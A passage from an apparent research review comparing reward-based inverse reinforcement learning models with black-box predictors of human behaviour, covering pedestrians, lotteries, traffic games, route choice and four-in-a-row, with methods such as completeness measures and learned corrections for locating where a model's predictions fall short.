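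The reward-based model beat both direct models at forecasting paths with a known start and destination. However, the formulas for the direct models don't include the destination, which the reward-based model has. Knowing the destination helped the recurrent networks in Porto a great deal, so the missing input, rather than better transfer, could explain much of the advantage. Two scenes are also a very small sample of environments, no matter how many people walk through them.

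*Transferable Pedestrian Motion Prediction Models at Intersections* (2018) has a better design because it gives the direct model an advantage by training and testing it at the same intersection. That model represents trajectories by sparse coding, as combinations of a few recurring patterns. The IRL model was significantly more accurate, even at an intersection where it had not been trained. This is good evidence that a reward can transfer, though it comes from only three intersections and concerns accuracy, not likelihood. The paper also doesn't show how a direct model with features of the intersection would do at a new one.

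Some evidence suggests that such models can transfer as well. *Goal Driven Long Term Trajectory Prediction* (2021) uses a neural network with one part for a person's goal and another for the path so far. The goal part picks out possible destinations from a labeled image of the scene and learns to rank them, so it needs no list of destinations for a new scene. In tests across scenes from two pedestrian data sets, ETH and UCY, its long-range predictions were significantly better than those of the best earlier model. The network benefits from modeling people's goals, but it doesn't infer a reward function.

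### New people and new lotteries

The pedestrian studies each cover two or three places. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) covers 44 environments, although its task involves no planning over time. It uses data from 14 papers in which people gave certainty equivalents for lotteries with two possible prizes. A certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a person considers just as good as the lottery. Each environment is a group of participants and contains between 72 and 8,906 judgments.

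Andrews and colleagues tested two economic models, expected utility theory and cumulative prospect theory, the second of which also allows for people distorting probabilities. The other two models are black boxes. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and kernel regression averages people's answers to similar lotteries. When they trained and tested the models on the same group, the black boxes were slightly more accurate for most groups.

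They then trained each model on one group and tested it on another. To make groups comparable, they divided the error by the lowest error any of the models achieved when fitted to the new group itself, so a value of 1 is close to ideal. The middle 90% of these values ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. Both models sometimes transferred almost perfectly, but the forest's bad cases were far worse.

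Andrews and colleagues also work out how far one can trust such a range for a group that nobody has tested yet. If there are n groups, r of them are used for training, and the range runs from the (1 − τ) quantile to the τ quantile, it will contain the new group's error with a probability of at least

2τ(n − r)/(n + 1) − 1.

With 44 groups, one training group and τ = 0.95, this is about 81%. The guarantee holds if the new group comes from the same population of groups as the old ones. It would not cover a group that differs from them systematically, as people might after a policy change.

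The black boxes' bad cases came from new lotteries, not from learning the quirks of one group of people and then failing on another. When Andrews and colleagues looked only at groups that had judged the same lotteries, the ranges for all the models were nearly identical.

A random forest shows why. Its predictions are averages of answers in the training data, so they can't exceed the highest of those answers. If it has only seen certainty equivalents of up to $20, it can't predict more than $20 for a lottery with a prize of $1,000. Prospect theory calculates a value from the prizes and probabilities, so it can still give a sensible answer. The result applies to black boxes trained on one group at a time, so one trained on lotteries of every size might lose much of this disadvantage.

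The paper defines a second measure, transfer deterioration, which compares a model's error in the new group with the error the *same* model makes after refitting there. A model that is equally bad everywhere gets a perfect score on this measure. So a reward-based model needs both low transfer deterioration and lower error in the new group than the direct behavior model.

### Games outside the training set

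In heavy traffic, each driver's best route depends on where the others are driving, so planning for one driver at a time is not enough. In *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) use regret, which is how much a player could gain by switching to another action while the others keep theirs. They require the predicted behavior to involve no more regret than the observed behavior, whatever weights the players give to features such as time and fuel, and choose the highest-entropy prediction that meets this condition. To predict behavior in a new game, they relate its regret to the regret observed in the old one.

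Waugh and colleagues tested this on seven simulated drivers with four routes each, giving 4⁷ = 16,384 possible outcomes. The drivers cared mostly about travel time and a little about fuel. In the original game, the regret-based model was close to its best score after only 16 observations, while a table of outcome frequencies needed about 10,000 to overtake it. They then changed the game in four ways. The table below shows the log loss in each new game (lower is better).

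| Change | Logistic model | Regret-based model |
|---|---|---|
| A new highway | 4.177 | 3.093 |
| An eighth driver | 4.060 | 3.477 |
| Fuel matters more to the drivers | 3.498 | 3.137 |
| Roadworks on the main road | 3.345 | 2.965 |

The best possible loss is about 2.7. With the new highway, the regret-based model's loss was about 0.4 above that and the logistic model's about 1.5 above. The units are unclear, because Waugh and colleagues put the loss of a uniform guess at about 6.8, but with 16,384 outcomes it should be 9.7 nats, or 14 bits. The ranking of the two models is therefore more reliable than the size of the gap.

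These tests compare the regret-based model only with the logistic model, which uses the same features but doesn't account for what individual drivers could gain by switching. Waugh and colleagues left out other methods that learn a strategy directly because they consider them incapable of general transfer. This is true of a table of frequencies, which has no entry for an outcome that involves the new highway, but not of a neural network that takes a game's features as input.

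The row in which fuel matters more is an odd test of reward transfer because the drivers' reward has changed, so weights inferred from the old game would be wrong. The regret-based model still did well, probably because its condition has to hold for any weights, so it relies less on having found the right ones. Its success in that game is evidence for modeling incentives, but not for having inferred the drivers' preferences.

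A longer version, *Computational Rationalization* (2013), adds data from people. In one experiment, four students at a time decided whether to enter a market in which each extra entrant lowered everyone's payoff. When the expected payoff was the only feature, the regret-based model predicted better than logistic regression at every sample size. When both models also received summaries of the earlier rounds, the gap narrowed, and logistic regression did best with little training data but the regret-based model overtook it with more. The paper explains that the history already reflects much of the players' strategic behavior.

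The paper also predicts when six hotel chains would open or close hotels in 40 Texas counties. Compared with a table of frequencies, logistic regression reduced the log loss by 2.6% and the regret-based model reduced it by 6.3%. The two models were equally good at predicting whether any chain would act in a given quarter, but the regret-based model was better at predicting which chain would act. Neither of these studies changed the environment between training and testing, so they show that incentives can help predict real decisions, but not that incentives help more when the environment changes.

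### Neural networks in unfamiliar games

Kolumbus and Noti (2019), in *Neural Networks for Predicting Human Interactions in Repeated Games*, tested whether direct methods can predict play in a game they were not trained on, which Waugh and colleagues had considered impossible. They used data from an experiment with 12 games. In each game, two players chose between two actions for 200 rounds, and a table gave the payoffs for each combination. For each game in turn, Kolumbus and Noti trained networks on the other 11 and predicted every move in the held-out game. The networks received the last 20 moves by both players but no payoffs.

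The best network, a convolutional one, had an average loss of 0.42 nats per move and an accuracy of 79.5%. Giving two actions equal probability would result in a loss of 0.69 nats. The network did better than five equilibrium models, which predict fixed proportions of each action, and two learning models, which adjust their predictions as payoffs come in. It even did better than a network trained only on other sessions of the same game, though that network was trained on far fewer moves.

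This is clear evidence against the idea that only a model with a reward can transfer to a new game. The networks must have learned habits that people bring to all 12 games. But the games are alike, since each has two players, two actions and an equilibrium that requires both players to mix their actions. The competing models were also fairly simple. According to Kolumbus and Noti, the two learning models would fail to predict someone who regularly alternates between two actions. The comparison doesn't include a planner that also remembers what a player has done.

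The network's 20 moves of history come from the new game, so it has data on how people behave there before it predicts anything. In the road example, this would be like predicting what drivers do three weeks after the closure, given a record of what each driver did every morning since. The planner had to predict what drivers would do before anyone had driven on the changed roads.

Kolumbus and Noti's results for shorter histories are closer to that situation. With only one earlier round, a network without payoffs did little better than assuming that players repeat their last move, and adding the payoffs improved its predictions significantly. With more than 11 rounds, the networks without payoffs predicted slightly better. So knowing the payoffs seems to matter most at the start, and a short record of players' behavior can replace it. This also fits the market-entry experiment, where the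 history features narrowed the gap.

### Learned rewards that fail away from the demonstrations

The studies so far mostly compare a direct model with a reward built from a short list of sensible features. A flexible reward, however, can fail to transfer. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show this in *BC-IRL* with a simulated point that has to move to the center of a plane. The paths of their four demonstrations form an X. Maximum-entropy IRL methods learned a reward that was high along the X and uniformly low elsewhere. This reward is enough to reproduce the demonstrations, but it doesn't guide an agent that starts between the arms of the X.

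Their alternative, BC-IRL, first improves a policy by reinforcement learning with the current reward. It then compares the improved policy's actions with the demonstrated ones, and changes the reward so that the next improvement will bring the policy's actions closer to the demonstrated ones. Because the policy explores while it learns, the reward has to be useful in places the demonstrations don't cover. In the example, BC-IRL learned a reward that rises smoothly towards the center from all directions.

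Szot and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target. In the 100 demonstrations, the targets were inside a cube with 0.2-meter sides. The tests used larger cubes, the largest with about 21 times the volume. The table shows how often the arm succeeded. For the columns labeled "reward", they kept only the learned reward and used it to train a new policy in the test setting. For the other two columns, they used the original policy unchanged.

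| Side of the test cube | BC-IRL reward | AIRL reward | AIRL policy | Behavior cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 100% | 96% | 89% | 86% |
| 0.40 m | 100% | 94% | 57% | 56% |
| 0.55 m | 76% | 34% | 38% | 35% |

In the largest cube, the reward from AIRL, which uses the maximum-entropy objective, was no more useful than a cloned policy, so we can't assume that an inferred reward will transfer just because it is a reward. But in the middle row of the table, the same AIRL reward led to success 94% of the time, compared with 56% for cloning. The table is therefore good evidence that these rewards can transfer better than a policy, although there is a limit to how far they transfer.

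The comparison between rewards and policies isn't quite even because the new policies, unlike the cloned policy, could practice in the test setting. This practice takes the place of a planner, so the advantage depends on having a simulator of the new environment.

Training time also explains part of AIRL's failure in the plane. With new starting points, its agents ended an average of 0.53 from the center after 5 million training steps, compared with 0.04 for BC-IRL. After 15 million steps, AIRL's average fell to 0.08. Its reward had a peak near the center, but the agents needed much longer to find it. An exact planner would have found the peak immediately, so the same reward can appear to transfer or not depending on how well the planner optimizes it.

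Szot and colleagues' criticism applies to rewards that neural networks learn without hand-designed features. A reward with a single weight on the distance to the target couldn't have learned the X. This is another reason to restrict the reward, besides the difficulty of interpreting a flexible one. But their experiments measure how often a simulated agent succeeds, so they don't show how well any of these rewards would predict people.

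### Real closures

There is little evidence either way about what people do when a real road network changes, which is the question in the road example. Tran and colleagues judge the transport evidence to be limited, based on a literature search up to August 2026 that they don't claim was exhaustive. The closest results are for new destinations in Shanghai and altered drivers in a merging simulation, and the roads didn't change in either case.

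A real closure would test the model of congestion as well as the reward and the planner. In the example, the planner moves 41% of all drivers from A to B, which would slow the road through B. Suppose that every additional 10 percentage points of drivers on that road add 0.4 minutes to the trip, and that each extra minute lowers a driver's reward by 0.5. Some drivers would then go back to A, and its share would settle at about 16% instead of 9.1%. A researcher who ignored congestion would predict the wrong traffic even with exactly the right reward.

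A single closure would be weak evidence, since either model could be right by luck. Andrews and colleagues mention a famous forecast of this kind, in which the economist Daniel McFadden predicted demand for BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's then-new rapid transit system. They point out that data from before and after an intervention are unlikely to be as similar as their 44 groups of participants, so their guarantee doesn't apply directly. It would apply to a collection of such interventions, each with its own before-and-after data. For route choice, that would mean fitting a planner and a cloned policy to the trips before each of several dozen closures, then scoring both on the trips that followed.

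## Tests that locate the source of a gap

Few cities will ever have several dozen road closures to study, but researchers can learn a lot about a likelihood gap from ordinary trips. They can compare the gap with how much of the behavior was predictable, improve the reward-based model one part at a time, or train a neural network to correct its predictions. They can also identify the decisions that a black-box model predicts well and the reward-based model doesn't.

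### Measuring completeness

Completeness puts a model's loss (its negative held-out log-likelihood) on a scale between a naive baseline and the best available predictor:

completeness = (baseline loss − model loss) / (baseline loss − best predictor's loss).

Suppose drivers choose among three turns. Guessing uniformly gives a loss of log 3, or 1.10 nats per decision. If a reward-based model has a loss of 0.45 and a neural network 0.35, the reward-based model's completeness is (1.10 − 0.45)/(1.10 − 0.35) = 87%.

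Completeness depends on both the network and the baseline. The network's loss is only an upper bound on the lowest achievable loss, so if someone trains a better network with a loss of 0.25, completeness falls to 76%, although the reward-based model hasn't changed. A baseline that accounts for most cars going straight on might have a loss of 0.60. Against that baseline, and with the original network, the reward-based model is only 60% complete. The gap itself, 0.10 nats, is therefore worth reporting next to the percentage.

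*Theory as data compression* (2026) defines completeness for the ideal case, using the model's best parameter setting and the best possible prediction rule, so only the restrictions on the model can lower its completeness. With real data, errors in estimating either model also affect completeness.

Simple experiments come close to the ideal case because many people face the same situation. Fudenberg and colleagues could therefore use a lookup table, which predicts the average earlier answer for each situation. In their lottery data, 179 people valued the same 50 lotteries. The mean squared error was 103.81 for predicting a lottery's expected value, 67.38 for cumulative prospect theory and 65.58 for the lookup table. Prospect theory was 95% complete, meaning that it achieved 95% of the table's reduction in error. For people's attempts to imitate coin flips, the better of two theories lowered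 the error only from 0.25 to 0.2492, while the table reached 0.2441. That theory was 14% complete, much less than prospect theory, though the theories' raw errors alone don't show this difference.

A lookup table is rarely possible for route choice because few trips share the same position, destination and time of day. Researchers then have to use a neural network and check that a larger network or more data wouldn't improve its score much.

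Completeness also depends on which decisions are in the data. Fudenberg and colleagues found that one theory of first moves in games was 68% complete on one set of games and 97% complete on another, in which one action was much better than the rest against an opponent who plays at random. Route data can have the same problem. If a researcher doubles the data in the three-turn example by adding junctions where both models predict every turn perfectly, completeness rises from 87% to 95%.

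A flexible model can also score high on completeness, so economists report restrictiveness as well. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* describes measuring it by fitting a theory to randomly generated patterns of behavior. The score runs from zero, for a perfect fit to every pattern, to one, for a fit no better than a simple baseline's. Prospect theory scored only 0.28 for lotteries with two prizes, so its 95% completeness on those lotteries is weaker evidence for the theory than it first appears.

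### A ladder of models

Completeness measures how much a model misses but doesn't show where the fault is. A series of models between the reward-based model and the black box, each relaxing one more restriction, can locate the fault. The log-likelihoods in this table are invented.

| Model | Log-likelihood per trip | Gain | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear reward | −3.0 | – | – |
| Flexible reward | −2.7 | 0.3 | 30% |
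| Flexible reward for each person | −2.3 | 0.4 | 40% |
| Reward for each person, plus memory | −2.1 | 0.2 | 20% |
| Black box | −2.0 | 0.1 | 10% |

The whole gap is 1.0 nat per trip, but each step's share of it depends on the order of the steps. Giving each person a separate reward before adding memory produces the largest gain, which might suggest that differences between drivers are the main source of the gap. Suppose a researcher instead adds memory to the flexible reward first and gets −2.25, then adds separate rewards and gets −2.1 as before. In this order, memory accounts for 45% of the gap and individual rewards for only 15%.

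The order of the two changes matters because they partly use the same information. A driver's earlier trips reflect some of her tastes, and a reward fitted to her trips reflects some of her habits. In the extreme case of the commute where each driver always repeats her own route, either memory or individual rewards can close nearly all of the 0.693-nat gap, so whichever is added first appears to account for nearly all of the improvement.

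Two changes may also help only when combined. Suppose two routes take equally long, one has a toll, and half of the drivers always take the toll route while the other half never do. Adding the toll to a shared reward doesn't help, because the best shared weight is zero. Separate rewards that include only minutes don't help either. Separate rewards that include the toll close nearly the whole gap.

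The Google Maps results of Barnes and colleagues show that, on real trips, the measured contributions of the reward and the planner can depend heavily on which is replaced first. Replacing the linear reward with their most flexible one and the maximum-entropy planner with their own lowered the loss by 1.56 nats per trip. If the reward changes first, it accounts for 1.55 nats of this and the planner for only 0.01. If the planner changes first, it accounts for 0.51. The flexible reward apparently made up for most of the maximum-entropy planner's shortcomings.

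The first step of the ladder is ambiguous for the same reason, so a gain there may not come from a missing reward feature. The researcher can try different planners with each reward and report the gain from every combination. Averaging each change's gain over every order in which the changes could be made gives each change a single share of the total gain, but the average hides how much the changes overlap.

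Studies of choices between lotteries have compared expected utility theory in this way with prospect theory, which adds distorted probabilities. Testing these theories usually requires a formula for utility, so a poor result might come from the formula rather than the theory. According to *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, Peterson and colleagues avoided this problem by letting neural networks learn the utilities and the distortion. When both theories were as flexible as possible, the distortion improved accuracy only slightly. With fixed formulas, it could have seemed more useful than it was by compensating for a badly chosen utility function.

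New information about people can also raise the best achievable accuracy without making the theory less complete. Fudenberg and colleagues sorted participants into three groups by their answers to five lotteries and predicted their answers to the other 45. The lookup table's error was 55.45 with the groups and 65.58 in the earlier test without them. Prospect theory, fitted separately to each group, was still about 96% complete. The two errors aren't strictly comparable because the tests used somewhat different people and lotteries, but the results suggest that much of the unexplained variation came from differences between people and little from the formula.

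Repeating the ladder with more training trips would show whether a step that seems useless is wrong or just needs more data.

### Learning a correction

Instead of building several models, a researcher can keep the reward-based model fixed and train a neural network to correct it. If π_R is the reward-based policy, the corrected policy is

π(a | s, x) ∝ π_R(a | s) exp g(a, x),

where g is the learned correction and x is whatever information the researcher lets it use. If g is zero for every action, the policy doesn't change. A correction that receives everything the black box receives should close the whole gap, given enough data, and reveals nothing new. The test becomes informative when the researcher varies x and compares the held-out scores.

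In the three-route network, when drivers ignore the second good road beyond J, a correction that receives only the driver's current position closes the gap of 0.06 nats per trip. This points to the reward or the planner. When fixed habits send 73% of drivers at J north, the current position doesn't help, because the reward-based model already predicts 73%. A correction that also receives each driver's earlier trips closes almost the whole gap, which points to habits or lasting differences between drivers. Similarly, a correction that helps only when it receives the type of GPS device would point to recording errors.

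Researchers who study travel choices use a related design, but usually to improve models rather than diagnose them. *Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Representation Learning* (2018) divides utility into a part that researchers specify and a part that a neural network learns. *ResLogit* (2019) adds a neural network correction to the utilities in a logit model, so that the utility of one option can depend on the others.

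*Incorporating Graph Neural Networks into Route Choice Models* (Ma and Seo, 2025) extends this idea to recursive logit. Its correction changes the reward, so it also affects earlier decisions through planning. Ma and Seo used 547,222 trips on a network of 1,026 major road links in Tokyo, training on three weekdays, validating on a fourth and testing on a fifth.

They tried two corrections that differ in their inputs. The local one adjusts the reward of a turn using the rewards of the other turns available at the same point. The wider one also uses the rewards of turns from nearby links. The last column of the table divides the weight on right turns by the weight on travel time, which gives the number of minutes a driver would spend to avoid a right turn. (In Japan, right turns cross oncoming traffic.)

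| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood | Weight on speed | Minutes per right turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive logit | 4 | −173,419 | 0.087 | 2.2 |
| Nested recursive logit | 7 | −150,386 | 0.396 | 2.2 |
| Local correction | 7,158 | −64,134 | −0.007 | 2.7 |
| Wider correction | 77,569 | −62,727 | −0.023 | 2.6 |

The local correction removed 63% of recursive logit's loss. The correction receives neither the driver's identity nor the earlier part of the trip, so this improvement can't come from individual habits or memory. The nested model, which lets the noise scale vary, achieved about a fifth of the wider correction's gain. Information about nearby links mattered much less, since the local correction achieved almost 99% of the wider correction's gain without it.

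However, the gain may have little to do with how turns affect each other. Both corrections have separate weights for particular pairs of links, so they can learn how popular each turn is, much as a reward with a separate value for every turn could. Testing a correction with about as many parameters but no information about the other turns would show how much of the gain comes from flexibility alone.

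The corrections also changed the apparent preferences. In recursive logit, drivers seem to prefer fast roads. With either correction, the weight on speed is close to zero and not significant at the 1% level, and drivers seem willing to spend about a fifth more time to avoid a right turn. The likelihood doesn't show whether the correction absorbed a real preference for speed, or whether drivers never cared about speed itself and it was a stand-in in recursive logit for something else about main roads. Ma and Seo included speed partly because more important roads tend to be faster.

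Their training objective can include a penalty that keeps the correction small. Increasing the penalty lowered predictive accuracy and eventually made the weight on speed positive again. The preference a researcher reports may therefore depend on how heavily she penalizes the correction.

One way to protect the specified part of a model is to keep its inputs out of the learned part. *Combining Discrete Choice Models and Neural Networks through Embeddings* (2021) describes this separation as an important condition for interpretable parameters. Ma and Seo's corrections don't meet this condition because they take the specified rewards as inputs. Separate inputs may not be enough, though, because a correction that receives each road's identity can learn which roads are fast without receiving their speeds. Fixing the reward weights before training the correction prevents them from changing, but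 it also preserves any errors in them.

Two corrections can also have nearly the same likelihood but respond differently to a closure. Ma and Seo show this with 200 invented trips on a network with four equally long routes, half from before a road closed and half from after. Route 1's share of trips rose by 32% after the closure and route 4's by 6%. The local correction's structure forces the two shares to rise by the same percentage, and it gave a 13% rise for both. The wider correction reproduced both changes, but the two corrections' total log-likelihoods differed by only 0.3 over the 200 trips. The training data included trips from after the closure, so this tests what each correction can represent, not how well it transfers.

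Tran and colleagues similarly warn that a neural component can improve predictions without showing where the improvement comes from. Choices may be correlated because routes share roads, because the same driver travels repeatedly, or because the random terms for similar options are related. They want researchers to state which kind of correlation a model represents and to test how drivers switch between routes when one route changes.

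### Finding the decisions that a model gets wrong

Checking a theory against a black box's predictions, instead of against people's recorded choices, works only with enough data. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths derive the condition. Suppose a choice equals a true pattern f plus random noise, and f̂ is the network's estimate of f. The difference between f̂ and a theory's prediction g is more informative than the difference between the data and g if

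E[2(f − g)(f̂ − f) + (f̂ − f)²] < noise variance.

The left-hand side shrinks as the network improves, so the condition holds once the data set is large enough. Researchers don't know f, so Agrawal and colleagues judged the data set large enough once the network began to predict better than the theory.

One test used about 15 million Moral Machine decisions in which a driverless car with no passengers must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The starting model gives each type of character a value, adds up the values in each group, and subtracts penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. It then applies the soft-optimal rule for a single decision. A neural network received the same information.

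The largest prediction error was misleading. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 answers favored saving a dog and three cats over four people. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% of people chose to kill the humans. The model predicted 12% for the unusual dilemma and the network predicted 17%, so changing the model to fit this case would have made it worse. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the result to noise, but chance could hardly produce it from 649 independent answers, so a recording fault seems more likely to me.

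The disagreements with the network were more useful. In the largest, the car could stay in its lane and kill a person who was crossing illegally, or swerve and hit an animal that was crossing legally. In one such dilemma, 30% of people let the car kill the person. The network predicted 27%. The model predicted 70% because its penalties for swerving and illegal crossing together outweighed the difference in value it assigned to a person and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues added a rule in favor of saving humans over animals, along with five similar contrasts such as young against old. They then repeated the comparison three times.

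| Model | Accuracy | Loss per choice |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 75.6% | 0.526 |
| With six contrasts | 76.0% | 0.511 |
| With more specific contrasts | 76.4% | 0.510 |
| With two-way combinations | 76.4% | 0.502 |
| With three-way combinations | 76.8% | 0.500 |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 0.500 |

(The losses are half of the paper's normalized AIC, a measure of fit that is practically twice the loss per choice with this much data.)

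The first round closed more than half of the gap, and the two models were level after the fourth. But it isn't clear that all the new terms belong in the reward. The contrasts depend on who is on both sides, so saving a given person no longer has a fixed value. People may hold a moral rule that humans come first, or they may look at the most obvious difference between the groups and ignore the rest. Both explanations predict the same answers here, although the rule would be a preference and the shortcut would be a way of choosing.

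In *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023) applied the method to four-in-a-row, a game that requires planning. Two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to line up four wins. The data came from a mobile app and include 10.9 million games that 1.2 million people played against a computer.

Their planner evaluates a position by its patterns of pieces, searches ahead along the most promising moves, and discards moves that look poor. It also overlooks some patterns at random, as people do. Earlier studies had tested and refined it. Kuperwajs and colleagues trained 25 networks of increasing size until the held-out score stopped improving. The best network had a loss of 1.87 nats per move, compared with 2.17 for the planner, so it gave a typical human move about 1.35 times the probability that the planner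 did.

The network and the planner both received only the current board, so unequal inputs can't explain the gap of 0.30. But the board shows where a player put earlier pieces, and the network can use this to predict the player's style. For example, people who started away from the center tended to continue there, as the network predicted, while the planner predicted moves near the center.

Most positions after the opening occurred only once in the data, so the planner's raw errors were hard to interpret. Kuperwajs and colleagues instead inspected the positions where its probabilities differed most from the network's, and made three changes:

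- They added a bonus for opening in a corner, which people do fairly often without any strategic reason. This improved the score only slightly.
- They added a weight for blocking an opponent who is about to win. Together with the corner bonus, it improved the log-likelihood by 0.031 per move.
- They added a value for lines that look promising but have no room for a fourth piece. This removed the disagreements that had suggested it but didn't improve the overall score any further.

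The best version therefore closed about 10% of the gap. The third change shows that a repair can fix the examples that prompted it but make other predictions worse.

The blocking weight also shows why a change that fixes a model's predictions doesn't identify what was wrong with the model. The original planner was already designed to avoid losing. It missed the threats because it gave blocking moves a low value and discarded them before looking ahead. Kuperwajs and colleagues fixed this by raising the value of those moves, but a planner that discarded fewer moves might have made the same predictions. A researcher who saw only the new weight could mistake it for a preference for defense.

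In other games, the same approach has led to different repairs. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* describes a study by Fudenberg and Liang of people's first moves in unfamiliar games. They looked at games where a learning algorithm predicted people's moves correctly and a simple theory didn't, and noticed that players avoided risky payoffs. Adding risk aversion to the theory made it as accurate as the algorithm. Hirasawa and colleagues studied repeated play, where an established learning model was only about 30% complete. Using a black-box model, they found that players sorted the actions into two classes and avoided repeating recent choices within a class. Adding this memory to the established model closed the gap.

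### Testing a repair on new choices

Searching millions of decisions for a model's mistakes will sometimes turn up patterns that don't recur, so Agrawal and colleagues recruited 2,086 people to test three of their findings in preregistered experiments. In one, people chose between saving a human and saving a dog. They saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than other humans, as the revised model had suggested. In another, people were expected to be more lenient towards children crossing illegally on their own than towards children with an adult, and three of the four predicted differences appeared. The last experiment, on people whose right to cross was unclear, confirmed all four predicted differences.

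These results show that the patterns are real, but not what causes them. People might save criminals less often because they value criminals less, or because they no longer apply the rule that humans come before animals. Agrawal and colleagues prefer the second explanation because the model already had a separate value for criminals and still needed an exception to the rule.

New data are most useful when they come from situations where the model is likely to fail. Fudenberg and Liang trained an algorithm to predict which games would be hard for their simple theory, generated new games of that kind and asked people to play them. The theory did poorly, and people's choices followed consistent patterns that another model explained better. Researchers could compare two repaired versions of a model in the same way, by generating situations where their predictions differ most.

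For four-in-a-row, these could be positions where a threat is still two moves away. The blocking weight applies only to immediate threats, so it wouldn't help the planner find a defense there. A planner that discards fewer moves would be more likely to find one. If people often defended early in such positions, that would be a reason to change the search rather than add a weight.
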